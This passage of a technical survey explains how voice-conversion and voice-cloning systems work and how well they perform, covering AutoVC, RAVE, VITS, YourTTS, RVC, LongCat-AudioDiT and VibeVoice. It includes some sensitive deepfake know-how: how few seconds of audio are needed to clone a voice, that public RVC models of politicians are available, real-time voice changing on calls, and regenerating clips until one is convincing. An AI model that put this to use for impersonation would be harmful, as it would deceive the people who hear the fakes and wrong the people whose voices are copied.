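| AutoVC's setting | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 3.85 | 70.5% |

Random guessing among the 40 speakers would be right 2.5% of the time, so AutoVC's setting still leaves a trace of the voice. The wide model also lacked one part of the training loss, so width is not the only difference. An earlier converter used adversarial training to remove the speaker's identity from its codes, but a similar classifier still identified the speaker from 45.1% of them in a test with 20 speakers. For AutoVC, the figure with the same 20 speakers was 14.2%. AutoVC could also imitate people absent from its training data, given about 20 seconds of their speech. Listeners mostly rated the naturalness of these conversions above 3 out of 5, while natural speech gets around 4.5. The converted voice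 resembled the target less when both the source and target speakers were new to the system.

A codebook also limits what a code can hold, so it might remove the voice in the same way. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) tested this in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* by training the same speech generator on different kinds of code, with no other information about the speaker. They then used a speaker-verification program to try to match the generated speech to the original speaker. In this test, an equal error rate near 50%, the level of guessing, means the program found almost no trace of the voice. All the codes came from HuBERT, a network that learns features of speech without transcripts.

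| Code | Equal error rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT's own features | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Trained to reconstruct the features, 256-entry codebook | 15.7% | 1.1% |
| Trained to transcribe speech, no codebook | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Trained to transcribe speech, 256-entry codebook | 46.6% | 2.7% |

Together, the codebook and the transcription task removed nearly all information about the speaker, but neither was enough on its own. The codebook seems to help mainly by limiting capacity, since cutting the continuous transcription code from 256 numbers to 8 raised its equal error rate from 8.6% to 39.7%. These rates reflect only how much of the voice one generator could recover, so the codes may hold more.

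AutoVC's success with a narrow code is compatible with this. Torres and colleagues trained their autoencoder without a separate description of the speaker, so discarding information about the voice would have increased its reconstruction error. AutoVC's content encoder could discard that information because the decoder received it from the speaker embedding.

In removing the speaker this thoroughly, the quantised transcription code also changed more words and lost most of the intonation. The pitch curve of speech generated from it correlated with the original at only 0.33, compared with 0.87 for the reconstruction code. A converter built on such a code needs another source for the intonation that distinguishes a question from a statement.

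In *Preliminary study on using vector quantization latent spaces for TTS/VC systems*, Luong and Yamagishi (2021) compared a VAE's continuous codes with a 160-entry codebook in the same cloning system. They adapted both versions to the voices of five Japanese women, using about 45 minutes of speech from each. Listeners preferred the VAE version for most speakers, usually by a small margin. The system can compute codes from either text or speech, and ideally the two sets would match. In one example sentence, they matched 54% of the time, mostly during silences.

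Accent does not belong clearly to either the speaker or the content. In *TVTSyn* (2026), which describes a voice converter for live speech, continuous content codes formed a tight cluster for each speaker. Narrow and quantised codes loosened those clusters but still separated native from non-native speakers. An accent changes the speech sounds, so a code that records the sounds faithfully will also record some of the accent.

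### Entanglement in RAVE

Caillon and Esling (2021) designed RAVE (Realtime Audio Variational autoEncoder) mainly for music, and it has none of these safeguards. They first train it as a VAE, judging the output by its spectrum so that inaudible differences between waveforms do not count as errors. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder adversarially to improve the sound. The model generates audio with 48,000 measurements per second of sound, and runs about 20 times faster than real time on a laptop's processor.

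RAVE's latent space has 128 dimensions, but most carry almost no information. On recordings of 110 speakers, Caillon and Esling found that 16 directions were enough for a close reconstruction. When they kept fewer, the output lost both speech sounds and speaker identity, which is consistent with the same directions carrying both.

Some kinds of conversion are possible despite entanglement. A RAVE model trained on speech can turn a violin recording into voice-like sound that follows the violin's pitch and loudness. The decoder adds the resonances of speech because it has learned to produce only speech. The user cannot specify the speaker or the words.

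Bargum, Lajboschitz and Erkut (2024), in *RAVE for Speech*, describe the output of RAVE models trained on speech as "babbling". To make converted speech intelligible, they removed the variational part and trained the encoder to predict speech units derived from HuBERT. They also randomly altered the pitch and resonances of the encoder's input, to make the speaker's voice an unreliable cue, and gave the decoder a speaker embedding. The word error rate was about 19% for new target voices, compared with 3% for the original recordings. The similarity score for new targets was 65%, compared with 77% for a much larger diffusion-based converter, and the source speaker's timbre sometimes remained audible.

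Bargum and colleagues suspect that the HuBERT units themselves contain traces of the speaker. Later measurements by Torres and colleagues support this. Speech generated from clustered HuBERT features alone had equal error rates of 32% to 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

Some evidence also suggests that simple shifts would miss part of what RAVE has learned. McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, trained RAVE models on strings, drums and singing, then tried to predict pitch, tempo and two measures of tone colour from activity inside the decoder. On natural audio, a linear rule explained about 41% of the variation on average, and a more flexible rule explained 56%. They studied the decoder's layers, not the latent vectors, so the result is only indirect evidence about latent arithmetic.

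### Controlling the style

A speaker can say the same words calmly or dramatically, so a text-to-speech system needs a setting for expression. In *Expressive Speech Synthesis via Modeling Expressions with Variational Autoencoder*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2018) added a VAE to VoiceLoop, a system that generates speech step by step from text. Their model, VAE-Loop, uses one latent vector for each sentence. During training, the encoder computes this vector from the recording. After training, the user samples it from the prior.

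The training data determine what this vector controls. When the model was trained on 21 speakers without speaker labels, the vector controlled the voice. One value gave a high, female-sounding voice, another gave a low, male-sounding one, and a point in between gave an intermediate pitch curve. When the same design was trained on audiobooks read by one man, the vector varied the reading between dramatic and calm.

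With the 21 speakers, VAE-Loop scored 3.25 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.51 for VoiceLoop without labels and 3.24 with them, so the latent vector made up for the missing labels. With the audiobook model, sampling from the full prior often produced unintelligible speech and scored 2.47, while using the same vector every time scored 3.03. Sampling from a narrower distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.7, scored 2.89. The margins of error were about 0.3, so the experiment does not show that the fixed vector was better than sampling from the narrower distribution, but the full prior evidently produced some vectors that the decoder handled badly.

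Zhang and colleagues choose the latent vector instead of drawing it at random. In their model of one audiobook narrator, a user can directly set the dimensions that control pitch height and pitch variation, and setting both combines their effects. Alternatively, the encoder computes the vector from a reference recording, and the system reads a given text in that style. Listeners found the results closer to the reference than those of a rival method, whether or not the text matched the recording. The reference affects only the delivery, because the model has only the narrator's voice.

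Researchers still use Hsu and colleagues' arithmetic, though often on speaker embeddings instead of a VAE's codes. Brito and Candido Junior (2026), in *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech*, applied it to Qwen3-TTS, which is built on a language model, without retraining the system. They averaged the speaker embeddings of angry speech, subtracted the average for neutral speech, and added the difference to the embedding of someone speaking neutrally. They did the same for happiness and sadness.

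When the difference came from one speaker, it carried some of that speaker's timbre, and the similarity to the intended voice was 0.81. Averaging the difference over four speakers raised the similarity to 0.91 with almost the same gain in emotion. Averaging tends to cancel the speakers' individual traits and keep what their angry speech has in common. All of these measurements come from software, and nobody has yet run a listening test.

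Brito and Candido Junior also gave Qwen3-TTS the codec codes of an angry recording with the speaker embedding of a neutral one, and the speech came out calm. So in this system, the vector meant to identify the speaker also sets much of the mood, and a clone made from an angry sample is likely to sound angry.

### Inventing a voice and copying one

A VAE can learn from a collection of speaker embeddings. Chen, Wang and Duan (2025), in *Generating Novel and Realistic Speakers for Voice Conversion*, trained a model called SpeakerVAE on 149,715 embeddings, one per utterance, from 1,151 audiobook readers. SpeakerVAE generates a new embedding, and an existing voice converter produces the audio, using that embedding in place of a real target speaker's and keeping the words and prosody of the source recording. The resulting voice belongs to no real person, which is useful for dubbing films or hiding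 a speaker's identity.

Chen and colleagues tried this with two converters, FACodec and CosyVoice2. The invented voices were slightly less varied than real ones, with an average similarity between pairs of 0.74 and 0.71, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for real speakers' voices passed through the same converters. An invented voice should also stay the same whoever supplies the source recording. Similarity across source speakers was 0.90 with CosyVoice2 but only 0.85 with FACodec, while different recordings of one real person scored 0.94 and 0.91.

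Leakage from the source speaker may explain part of the weaker result, since *Kanade* (2026) reports that FACodec keeps most speaker information in the codes meant for content. Leakage cannot explain all of it, because embeddings drawn from a simpler statistical model, a mixture of Gaussians, reached 0.90 with FACodec, although the speech was much harder to understand.

Average similarities cannot rule out that a sampled voice comes close to a real person's, but the user could not choose whom it resembles, because sampling draws from a distribution over voices in general. A forger who wants the politician's voice needs evidence of what it sounds like, usually a recording, which an encoder can use to locate that voice among the others. AutoVC did this with 20 seconds of speech, while Luong and Yamagishi used 45 minutes of speech to adapt their system to each speaker. An invented voice can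 still deceive, for instance as an anonymous witness who does not exist, and investigators then have no real speaker's recordings to compare with the fake.

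## Voice cloning systems built as a single variational autoencoder

RAVE models trained on speech produce babble because the user cannot specify the words. VITS, a text-to-speech system from 2021, is also a VAE that generates waveforms directly, but its prior depends on the input text. Several popular open-source voice tools are based on VITS.

Kim, Kong and Son (2021), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*, designed VITS to replace the usual pair of networks. Developers normally train the spectrogram generator and the vocoder separately, then train the vocoder further on the first network's imperfect spectrograms. In VITS, a sequence of latent vectors takes the place of the spectrogram, and all the parts train together. There are six parts, and all except the discriminator still have a role once training is over:

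| Part | What it does | Text-to-speech | Voice conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior encoder | Turns a recording into distributions over latent vectors | No | Yes |
| Text encoder | Gives a Gaussian for each speech sound in the text | Yes | No |
| Normalising flow | Translates between simple and complex distributions | Yes | Yes |
| Duration predictor | Draws a length for each speech sound | Yes | No |
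| Decoder | Turns latent vectors into a waveform | Yes | Yes |
| Discriminator | Learns to tell generated speech from real speech | No | No |

For each second of speech, the posterior encoder outputs about 86 pairs of 192-dimensional vectors, μ and σ. Training maximises the objective of a conditional VAE, but only the prior receives the condition c, which consists of the text and the timing of its sounds. The reconstruction term compares mel spectrograms of the original and the output, so it gives most weight to the frequencies people hear best.

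The VITS decoder receives no text, unlike the decoder in the system by Zhang and colleagues, so the latent vectors must also encode the words. The KL term penalises these vectors only for departing from what the model predicts from the text.

### The prior and the normalising flow

The text encoder outputs the mean and width of a Gaussian for each speech sound. If the vowel in "won" lasts for eight latent vectors, all eight get the same Gaussian. Real vowels change over time, and each moment depends on the ones around it, so eight independent draws from one Gaussian would describe a vowel badly.

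A normalising flow is a network that turns a simple distribution into a complex one and can also run exactly in reverse. VITS builds its flow from coupling layers. Each layer splits a vector into two parts, leaves the first alone, and shifts the second by an amount computed from the first:

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + m(z₁))

To reverse the layer, the software recomputes m(z₁) from the unchanged part and subtracts the result. The software never has to invert m, so m can be a large neural network. In VITS, m also takes neighbouring moments as input, so the flow can represent how a sound develops. Swapping the two parts between layers lets the flow alter every number.

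The prior probability of a latent vector z is then

p(z|c) = N(f(z); μ(c), σ(c)) × |det ∂f/∂z|

N is the text encoder's Gaussian. The determinant corrects for any stretching of the space, since stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume. VITS only shifts values, which doesn't stretch the space, so its determinant is always 1.

When Kim and colleagues removed the flow, naturalness ratings fell to 2.98 out of 5 from 4.50, the same score real recordings received in that test. A plain Gaussian prior for each sound evidently differed too much from the codes the decoder was trained on.

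### Timing the sounds

The training recordings come with transcripts, but nobody has marked when each sound begins. VITS works this out at every training step with a procedure called monotonic alignment search. The software calculates how probable each latent vector is under each sound's Gaussian, then looks for the assignment with the highest total log-probability. The sounds must stay in order, and none may be skipped. Here are invented log-probabilities for two sounds and four moments:

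| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "w" | −1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| "o" | −5 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Changing from "w" to "o" after the second moment gives a total of −5. Changing one moment earlier gives −6, and one moment later −8, so the best alignment gives each sound two moments. A whole sentence has too many possible alignments to try one by one. Instead, the search goes through the recording moment by moment and, for each sound, keeps only the best total among alignments that end on that sound. That total is the current log-probability plus the higher of two totals from the previous moment, one for the same sound and one for the sound before it.

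A newly typed sentence has no recording to align, so VITS sets the timing with a duration predictor, which is trained on the durations that the alignment search found. The predictor is a second flow that turns random noise into a length for each sound. Flows of this kind need continuous values and at least two numbers to split, but a duration is a single whole number. Training therefore subtracts a random fraction from each duration, so that 8 might become 7.4, and pairs the result with an extra random number.

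Kim and colleagues conclude that random durations sound more realistic than fixed ones. The ratings, 4.43 for random durations and 4.39 for fixed ones, differ by less than the 0.06 margin of error, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Adversarial training

Trained on reconstruction error alone, the decoder would tend to produce the blurred averages typical of VAEs. Adversarial training adds the discriminator, which receives real waveforms y and generated waveforms G(z) and learns to score the real ones 1 and the generated ones 0. The two networks minimise opposing losses:

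Discriminator: (D(y) − 1)² + D(G(z))²

Decoder: (D(G(z)) − 1)²

If the discriminator scores a generated clip 0.3, the clip adds 0.09 to the discriminator's loss and 0.49 to the decoder's. The gradient passes back through the discriminator to the decoder, showing which changes to the waveform would raise the score. As the decoder improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler faults.

The VITS discriminator consists of several smaller networks. One examines the full waveform, and each of the others examines only every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh measurement, which exposes faults in the repeating patterns of voiced speech. The decoder also learns to make the discriminator's internal activity similar for a real clip and its reconstruction.

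Kim and colleagues compared VITS with two-stage systems, first on one narrator and then on 109 English speakers. Both two-stage systems used a HiFi-GAN vocoder with extra training on generated spectrograms. The VITS decoder is also based on HiFi-GAN's design.

| Naturalness out of 5 | One narrator | 109 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.46 | 4.38 |
| VITS | 4.43 | 4.38 |
| Glow-TTS with vocoder | 4.32 | 3.82 |
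| Tacotron 2 with vocoder | 4.25 | 3.19 |

Listeners who compared VITS with real recordings slightly preferred the recordings, by about 0.1 points for the narrator and 0.25 points for the 109 speakers, on the scale from −3 to 3. VITS had trained on all of these voices, so the scores don't measure how well it copies a new voice. VITS generated speech 67 times faster than real time on a single graphics processor.

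### Why every run sounds different

VITS samples randomly twice each time it synthesizes a sentence. The first sample, in the duration predictor, sets how long each sound lasts. The second draws a latent vector for each moment of speech from the text encoder's Gaussians, and affects pitch and finer detail. The inverted flow and the decoder then produce the waveform without further randomness.

Kim and colleagues had several systems generate the sentence "How much variation is there?" 100 times. Glow-TTS, whose durations are fixed, produced recordings of the same length every time. VITS's recordings varied in length about as much as Tacotron 2's, and their pitch curves also differed from run to run. In these experiments, VITS sampled from its prior with the standard deviation cut to two-thirds of the learned value. Akuzawa and colleagues had found that sampling from a narrower prior gave more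 reliable speech.

A user has to fix the seed of the random number generator to get the same waveform twice, according to *VITS*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. A forger can therefore generate a line repeatedly and keep the most convincing version. An investigator who has the same model and text, but not the seed, should not expect to reproduce a suspect clip exactly.

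### Converting speech from one speaker to another

When the training data includes several speakers, the flow and the decoder also receive the speaker's identity. The text encoder does not, so its Gaussians for the sounds of "won" are the same for everyone. Training can fit many voices to the same Gaussians only if the flow removes the differences between the voices. *Adversarial Speaker-Consistency Learning Using Untranscribed Speech Data for Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech* (2022) therefore describes the flow's output as speaker-independent. Running the flow in reverse with a speaker's identity adds that speaker's voice.

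Voice conversion uses the flow in both directions. To change speaker A into speaker B, VITS encodes A's recording x, removes A's voice, adds B's, and decodes:

z ~ q(z|x, A)

e = f(z|A)

ŷ = G(f⁻¹(e|B)|B)

Suppose z is (1.0, 2.0) and the coupling layer uses the first number to compute a shift of −0.5 for speaker A. Adding the shift to the second number makes e (1.0, 1.5). If the shift for speaker B is 0.3, running the layer in reverse subtracts 0.3 from the second number and gives (1.0, 1.2), which the decoder turns into sound. Hsu and colleagues added the same difference between two speakers to every segment, but the shift in VITS depends on the rest of the code, so it can differ between a vowel and an "s".

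This process needs no transcript, and it preserves the timing of speaker A's speech because the number of latent vectors stays the same. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the converted pitch curves rose and fell like the original's, but at a different overall level. However, the design makes only the text encoder's Gaussians independent of the speaker. A recording's code e varies around their means, and that variation could retain traces of A.

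### YourTTS and speakers absent from training

VITS learns one embedding for each speaker in its training data, so it has none for anyone else. *YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with embeddings from a separate network already trained to recognise speakers, which can compute an embedding from a few seconds of anyone's speech. The posterior encoder, flow, duration predictor and decoder all receive this embedding. YourTTS also added languages besides English, and an optional loss that trains the model to generate speech whose embedding is close to that of the real recording.

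The YourTTS paper tested the model on speakers who were not in its training data. The similarity scores come from a different network than the one that supplied the speaker embeddings. The scores for real speech compare the reference clip with other recordings of the same person.

| Test speakers | Training speakers | Similarity score (real speech) | Listeners' similarity rating (real speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
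| English, same collection as training | About 100 | 0.864 (0.824) | 4.16 (4.19) |
| English audiobook readers | About 100 | 0.754 (0.931) | 3.98 (4.22) |
| English audiobook readers | More than 1,200 | 0.856 (0.931) | 4.07 (4.22) |
| Portuguese | More than 1,200, one of them Portuguese | 0.798 (0.902) | 3.07 (4.41) |

YourTTS worked well for new speakers whose recordings resembled those it was trained on, and less well for other recordings. Training on more speakers narrowed the gap. The extra loss raised most of the similarity scores but did not clearly improve listeners' ratings.

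In the first row, the clones scored higher than the speakers' own recordings. Casanova and colleagues suspect that audible breathing lowered the scores of the real speech. They again found clones scoring higher in a later test, and suggest that the model had copied the reference clip's recording conditions and distortions, which the person's other recordings lack. A similarity score above that of real speech is therefore weak evidence about the voice itself.

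YourTTS can also convert speech into a voice it was not trained on. Conversions between English speakers scored 4.07 for similarity, and those between Portuguese speakers scored 3.43. The Portuguese conversions were worse for women than for men because the only Portuguese voice in training was a man's.

Training the model further on the target improved the match. Casanova and colleagues tried this with four people:

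| Speaker | Audio used | Similarity rating, before and after | Naturalness rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English man | 61 seconds | 4.04, 4.08 | 4.11, 4.17 |
| English woman | 44 seconds | 4.11, 4.17 | 4.12, 4.10 |
| Portuguese man | 31 seconds | 3.35, 4.19 | 4.03, 3.74 |
| Portuguese woman | 20 seconds | 2.77, 4.43 | 3.59, 3.48 |

They conclude that 20 seconds of audio is enough to capture a voice, but that good quality takes more than 45 seconds. The two shortest samples were also the only two in Portuguese, so the drop in naturalness may be due as much to the language as to the amount of audio.

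The system sometimes gave sounds unnatural lengths. It also mispronounced words, especially in Portuguese, partly because it reads ordinary spelling instead of phonetic symbols. In their survey, Sun and colleagues add that its style can drift over long passages and that noisy reference clips cause problems.

### so-vits-svc and Retrieval-based Voice Conversion

Two open-source projects turned VITS into voice converters by replacing its text input. The first, so-vits-svc, converts singing. SvcDevelopTeam's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion*, its documentation, explains that a content encoder extracts speech features from the source recording and feeds them directly into VITS. This preserves the source's melody and intonation, which a transcript would discard. The features already follow the recording's timing, so the converter doesn't need to search for an alignment or predict durations.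 The developers also replaced the vocoder to stop interruptions in the sound.

Unlike text, speech features can contain traces of the source speaker. SvcDevelopTeam calls the result timbre leakage. Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), which RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* describes as "based on VITS", reduces this leakage by replacing each feature vector from the source with the most similar one from the target's training recordings. Any trace of a voice in the replacement is then the target's. *AutoVisual Fusion Suite* (2024) compares this replacement step to the codebook of a VQ-VAE, because both map unfamiliar input to a known entry.

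The substitution can be partial. If h is the source feature and h_match the retrieved one, the converter uses

h′ = r × h_match + (1 − r) × h

With h = (0.8, 0.2), h_match = (0.6, 0.4) and r = 0.5, the result is (0.7, 0.3). Later, so-vits-svc adopted retrieval from RVC, alongside an older method that groups the target's features into clusters. SvcDevelopTeam reports that using clusters alone makes the words less distinct, and that retrieval is slightly clearer but slower. Torres and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their codebooks, where the codes that hid the speaker best also changed the most words.

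The two projects have converged in other ways. The version of so-vits-svc that added retrieval also switched to features from ContentVec, a variant of HuBERT designed to exclude information about the speaker. RVC's feature network appears as HuBERT in its documentation, but SvcDevelopTeam lists the same file as ContentVec. Version 2 of RVC takes feature vectors of 768 numbers instead of 256, drawn from a deeper layer, and adds three discriminators.

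Unlike YourTTS, so-vits-svc and RVC are not designed to work from a few seconds of the target's speech. *kNN-SVC* (2025) could not include so-vits-svc in its zero-shot comparison because so-vits-svc identifies speakers by fixed labels, so it had to add 30% of the test singers' recordings to so-vits-svc's training data. RVC starts from a base model trained on almost 50 hours of speech, and RVC-Project recommends at least ten minutes of clean recordings of the target. According to the project's short description in Ecosyste.ms' directory entry, *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*, ten minutes or less is enough to train a good model.

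*Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion* (2025) found that RVC left pitch curves, timing and rhythm nearly unchanged but shifted the resonances that help identify a speaker. The recordings formed a separate cluster for each speaker until they were converted to a single target voice, when the clusters merged. Because RVC copies mainly the timbre of a voice, someone using it to imitate a politician would have to supply the politician's delivery.

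SvcDevelopTeam wanted people to make anime characters sing, and its terms forbid political and illegal uses. But the software runs offline, so the developers cannot control how people use it. *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* (2023) obtained ready-made RVC models of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Taylor Swift from a public repository. A user with such a model needs no recordings of the target. RVC is also fast enough to change a caller's voice during a conversation.

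### Newer designs and continued use

Diffusion-based converters have since outperformed the VITS family in several comparisons. Seed-VC, introduced in *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (2024), outperformed OpenVoice, a converter based on YourTTS. *REF-VC* (2025) found that its own diffusion model matched the target speaker significantly better than a VITS-based converter did, and about as well as Seed-VC. However, Seed-VC tends to copy the prosody of the target's sample clip, and its prosody becomes less stable when that clip has a marked style.

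The older designs can still score well. *GenVC* (2025) compared its converter with three established systems, and YourTTS had the highest automatic similarity score, 0.885, although the next two were within 0.007 of it. Researchers also still build experiments on YourTTS. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), for example, used it to compare speaker encoders. According to Hugging Face, the text-to-speech voices in Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project also use the VITS architecture.

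SvcDevelopTeam has archived so-vits-svc, but the project's documentation points to enthusiasts who maintain their own versions. By March 2025, two years after its release, RVC had about 28,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and almost 4,000 copies on the site.

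## Cloning a voice from seconds of audio and generating whole conversations

VITS trains its VAE together with its text encoder. In many newer systems, developers train a VAE first, freeze it, and use a second, larger network, called the generator here, to compose speech. The VAE's encoder turns a few seconds of the target's voice into latent vectors. The generator takes those vectors and a text, and produces latent vectors for speech that nobody recorded. The VAE's decoder turns these new vectors into sound.

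LongCat-AudioDiT, from the Chinese company Meituan, and Microsoft's VibeVoice both work this way:

| | LongCat-AudioDiT | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2026 | August 2025 |
| Latent vectors per second | 11.72 | 7.5 |
| Numbers in each vector | 64 | 64 |
| Sound covered by one vector | 85 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds |
| Size of the VAE | 157 million parameters | About 680 million parameters |
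| Generator | Flow-matching network, up to 3.5 billion parameters | Language model of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, with a small diffusion network |
| Order of generation | Whole clip at once | One vector after another |

The VAE mainly helps the generator by compressing the audio. It reduces a second of sound from 24,000 measurements to about 750 latent numbers in LongCat-AudioDiT and 480 in VibeVoice, whereas VITS used about 16,500 per second.

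### Diffusion and flow matching

A sentence can be spoken in many ways. A network trained to predict the latent vectors for that speech in one step, by minimising squared error, would produce an average of the possible versions. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by starting from random noise and turning it into a latent vector in small steps.

To train a diffusion model, the software takes a latent vector z from a real recording and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

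z(t) = √ᾱₜ × z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the mixture becomes noisier. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a condition such as the text, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise ε. If z is 2, ε is −1 and ᾱₜ is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −1, the software can recover z as (1.0 + 0.6)/0.8 = 2. To generate speech, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network estimates.

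Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise vector z₀ to a real latent vector z₁:

zₜ = (1 − t) × z₀ + t × z₁

A point moving along this line from t = 0 to t = 1 has the constant velocity z₁ − z₀. The network learns to predict that velocity from zₜ. When generating, it does not know z₁, so the software starts at a random z₀ and follows the predicted velocities v in steps of length Δt:

zₜ₊Δₜ = zₜ + v × Δt

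LongCat-AudioDiT takes 16 such steps. According to *LongCat-AudioDiT* (2026), by Meituan's LongCat team, the two methods belong to the same mathematical family, and developers often choose flow matching because it is simpler and needs no noise schedule.

Taking several steps prevents the averaging. Suppose one latent dimension is 2 when a speaker stresses "won" and −2 when they do not, and both are equally common. A one-step prediction would be 0, a delivery nobody uses. The first step of flow matching also heads toward 0, because pure noise contains no information about which delivery to choose. But suppose the value has reached 0.9 by t = 0.5. It could lie on a line from noise at −0.2 to 2, or on a line from noise at 3.8 to −2. Gaussian noise is over a thousand times less likely to be near 3.8 than near −0.2, so the network predicts a velocity of almost 2.2, and the value ends up near 2.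 Another random start can lead to −2, so the same text and voice sample can produce different deliveries.

Both systems also exaggerate the influence of the text and the voice sample, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with these conditions and one without, and the software moves the result further in the direction of the difference:

v_guided = v + α × (v − v_without)

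If v is 1.0 with the conditions and 0.8 without them, setting α to 4 gives 1.8. LongCat-AudioDiT learns to predict without conditions because training withholds both the text and the voice context 10% of the time.

Strong guidance can add audible artefacts. The LongCat team attributes them to the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the prediction and only makes it larger. The team therefore shrinks that part and keeps the part at right angles to the prediction. This raised an automatic naturalness score from 3.06 to 3.16 and left speaker similarity unchanged.

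### Learning to clone by filling in hidden speech

LongCat-AudioDiT gets its ability to clone from a training task that it shares with Voicebox, an earlier system from Meta. The software hides a continuous stretch of a recording's latent vectors, and the network has to generate the hidden part from the visible part and the text. The loss is

L = E‖(1 − m) ⊙ ((z₁ − z₀) − v(zₜ, t, z_ctx, q))‖²

Here E is the average over training examples and random draws, z_ctx is the visible part of the recording, and q is the text. The mask m is 1 where the recording is visible and 0 where it is hidden, so only errors in the hidden part count.

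Suppose a training clip contains "I lost the election, and I have called my opponent", with the audio after the comma hidden. The network gets the missing words from the text, but it can infer the speaker's pitch, timbre and accent, and the sound of the room, only from the audio before the comma. That audio is good evidence because the voice and the room rarely change within a clip. The training data contains a vast range of voices, so the network does best by learning a general method of continuing any voice it is given.

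To clone a voice, a user supplies a sample as the visible part and asks for a new sentence as the hidden part. The network fills in the hidden part as it did in training, except that no original exists. YourTTS had to summarise a voice in a single speaker embedding, but this network can use every latent vector of the sample, including those that reflect the speaker's mood or the room. The hidden part can also lie inside a real recording, so the same training lets the network replace only part of it.

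The LongCat team found a flaw in how earlier systems applied this method. The loss ignores the visible part, so the network's predictions there can be anything. During generation, those systems still used these predictions to update a noisy copy of the voice sample, and the copy drifted from the values the network was trained on. LongCat-AudioDiT replaces the copy at every step with the correct mixture of sample and noise. It also leaves the copy out of the prediction made without conditions, because the copy would leak the voice into that prediction. Together, these changes raised the smaller model's speaker similarity from 0.769 to 0.812 in a Chinese test, with no change to the VAE.

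LongCat-AudioDiT processes text with a pretrained language model, but using only that model's final layer produced poorly intelligible speech. The team suspects that this layer represents meaning well but has lost much of the information about spelling and sound. Adding the model's first layer, which represents the individual words, solved the problem. The system learns from the data which part of the text each moment of speech belongs to, without an equivalent of VITS's alignment search or duration predictor.

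The largest version has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on a million hours of Chinese and English speech, about 17 times as much as VALL-E. A speech recogniser produced the transcripts. The team tested it on the Seed benchmark, a collection of short voice samples and texts that came with Seed-TTS, a rival system. Speaker similarity was as follows:

| | Chinese (Seed-ZH) | Difficult Chinese (Seed-Hard) | English |
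|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.755 | – | 0.734 |
| Seed-TTS, diffusion version | 0.809 | – | 0.790 |
| Seed-TTS, hybrid version | 0.796 | 0.776 | 0.762 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT, 1 billion parameters | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.762 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT, 3.5 billion parameters | 0.818 | 0.797 | 0.786 |

On Seed-ZH, the largest model scored 0.818, compared with 0.809 for Seed-TTS's diffusion version. On Seed-Hard, it scored 0.797, compared with 0.776 for the hybrid version. In English, the diffusion version scored slightly higher.

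The first row shows that both systems scored higher than real recordings of the same people, as YourTTS had in some of its tests. A score above 0.755 may therefore reflect closer copying of the sample, not a more convincing likeness of the person. The team used only software scores, so the evaluation doesn't show whether listeners would hear any difference between 0.809 and 0.818.

### Why a better VAE can produce worse speech

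The decoder cannot restore details that the latent vectors lack, so a VAE that reconstructs recordings more faithfully should allow better synthesis. The LongCat team tested this by training VAEs of different sizes and frame rates and training a separate one-billion-parameter generator for each.

Increasing the latent vectors from 64 numbers to 128 and then 256 improved the reconstructions every time but made the generated speech worse. In reconstruction, the encoder computes every number from a real recording, whereas in generation the second network has to produce all the numbers itself and make them consistent with one another. Extra numbers that record fine detail help the decoder only if the second network can get them right.

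Even with a larger generator of 3.5 billion parameters, 128-number vectors gave a worse overall result than 64-number vectors, although speaker similarity was marginally higher.

The frame rate had a similar effect. At 23.44 vectors per second, neighbouring vectors are closely related, and the generator had trouble keeping them consistent. Slower rates gave better synthesis overall, although the VAE lost some fine detail in reconstruction. The team chose 64 numbers per vector and 11.72 vectors per second.

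The team also compared its VAE, which compresses waveforms, with one that compresses mel spectrograms and needs a vocoder to produce sound. In Chinese, speaker similarity was 0.812 for the waveform version and 0.706 for the spectrogram version. In English, the scores were 0.762 and 0.714. The team concludes that converting latent vectors to a spectrogram and then to sound destroys fine detail that identifies a voice. But the spectrogram VAE was an existing one designed for music. The team checked that it reconstructed speech well, but its own findings show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a VAE suits a generator. Some of the gap may therefore come from that particular VAE.

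### Writing a conversation for several voices

LongCat-AudioDiT was trained on clips of up to 60 seconds, but a conversation can last an hour, and its speakers have to react to one another and keep the same voice throughout. In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, according to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

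The user provides a voice sample for each speaker and a script with speaker labels. The VAE's encoder turns the samples into latent vectors, and the software joins these to the script in one long sequence. The samples need no transcripts. VibeVoice then repeats the same cycle 7.5 times for each second of speech:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5, reads the samples, the script and all the speech generated so far. It outputs a vector that summarises what should come next.
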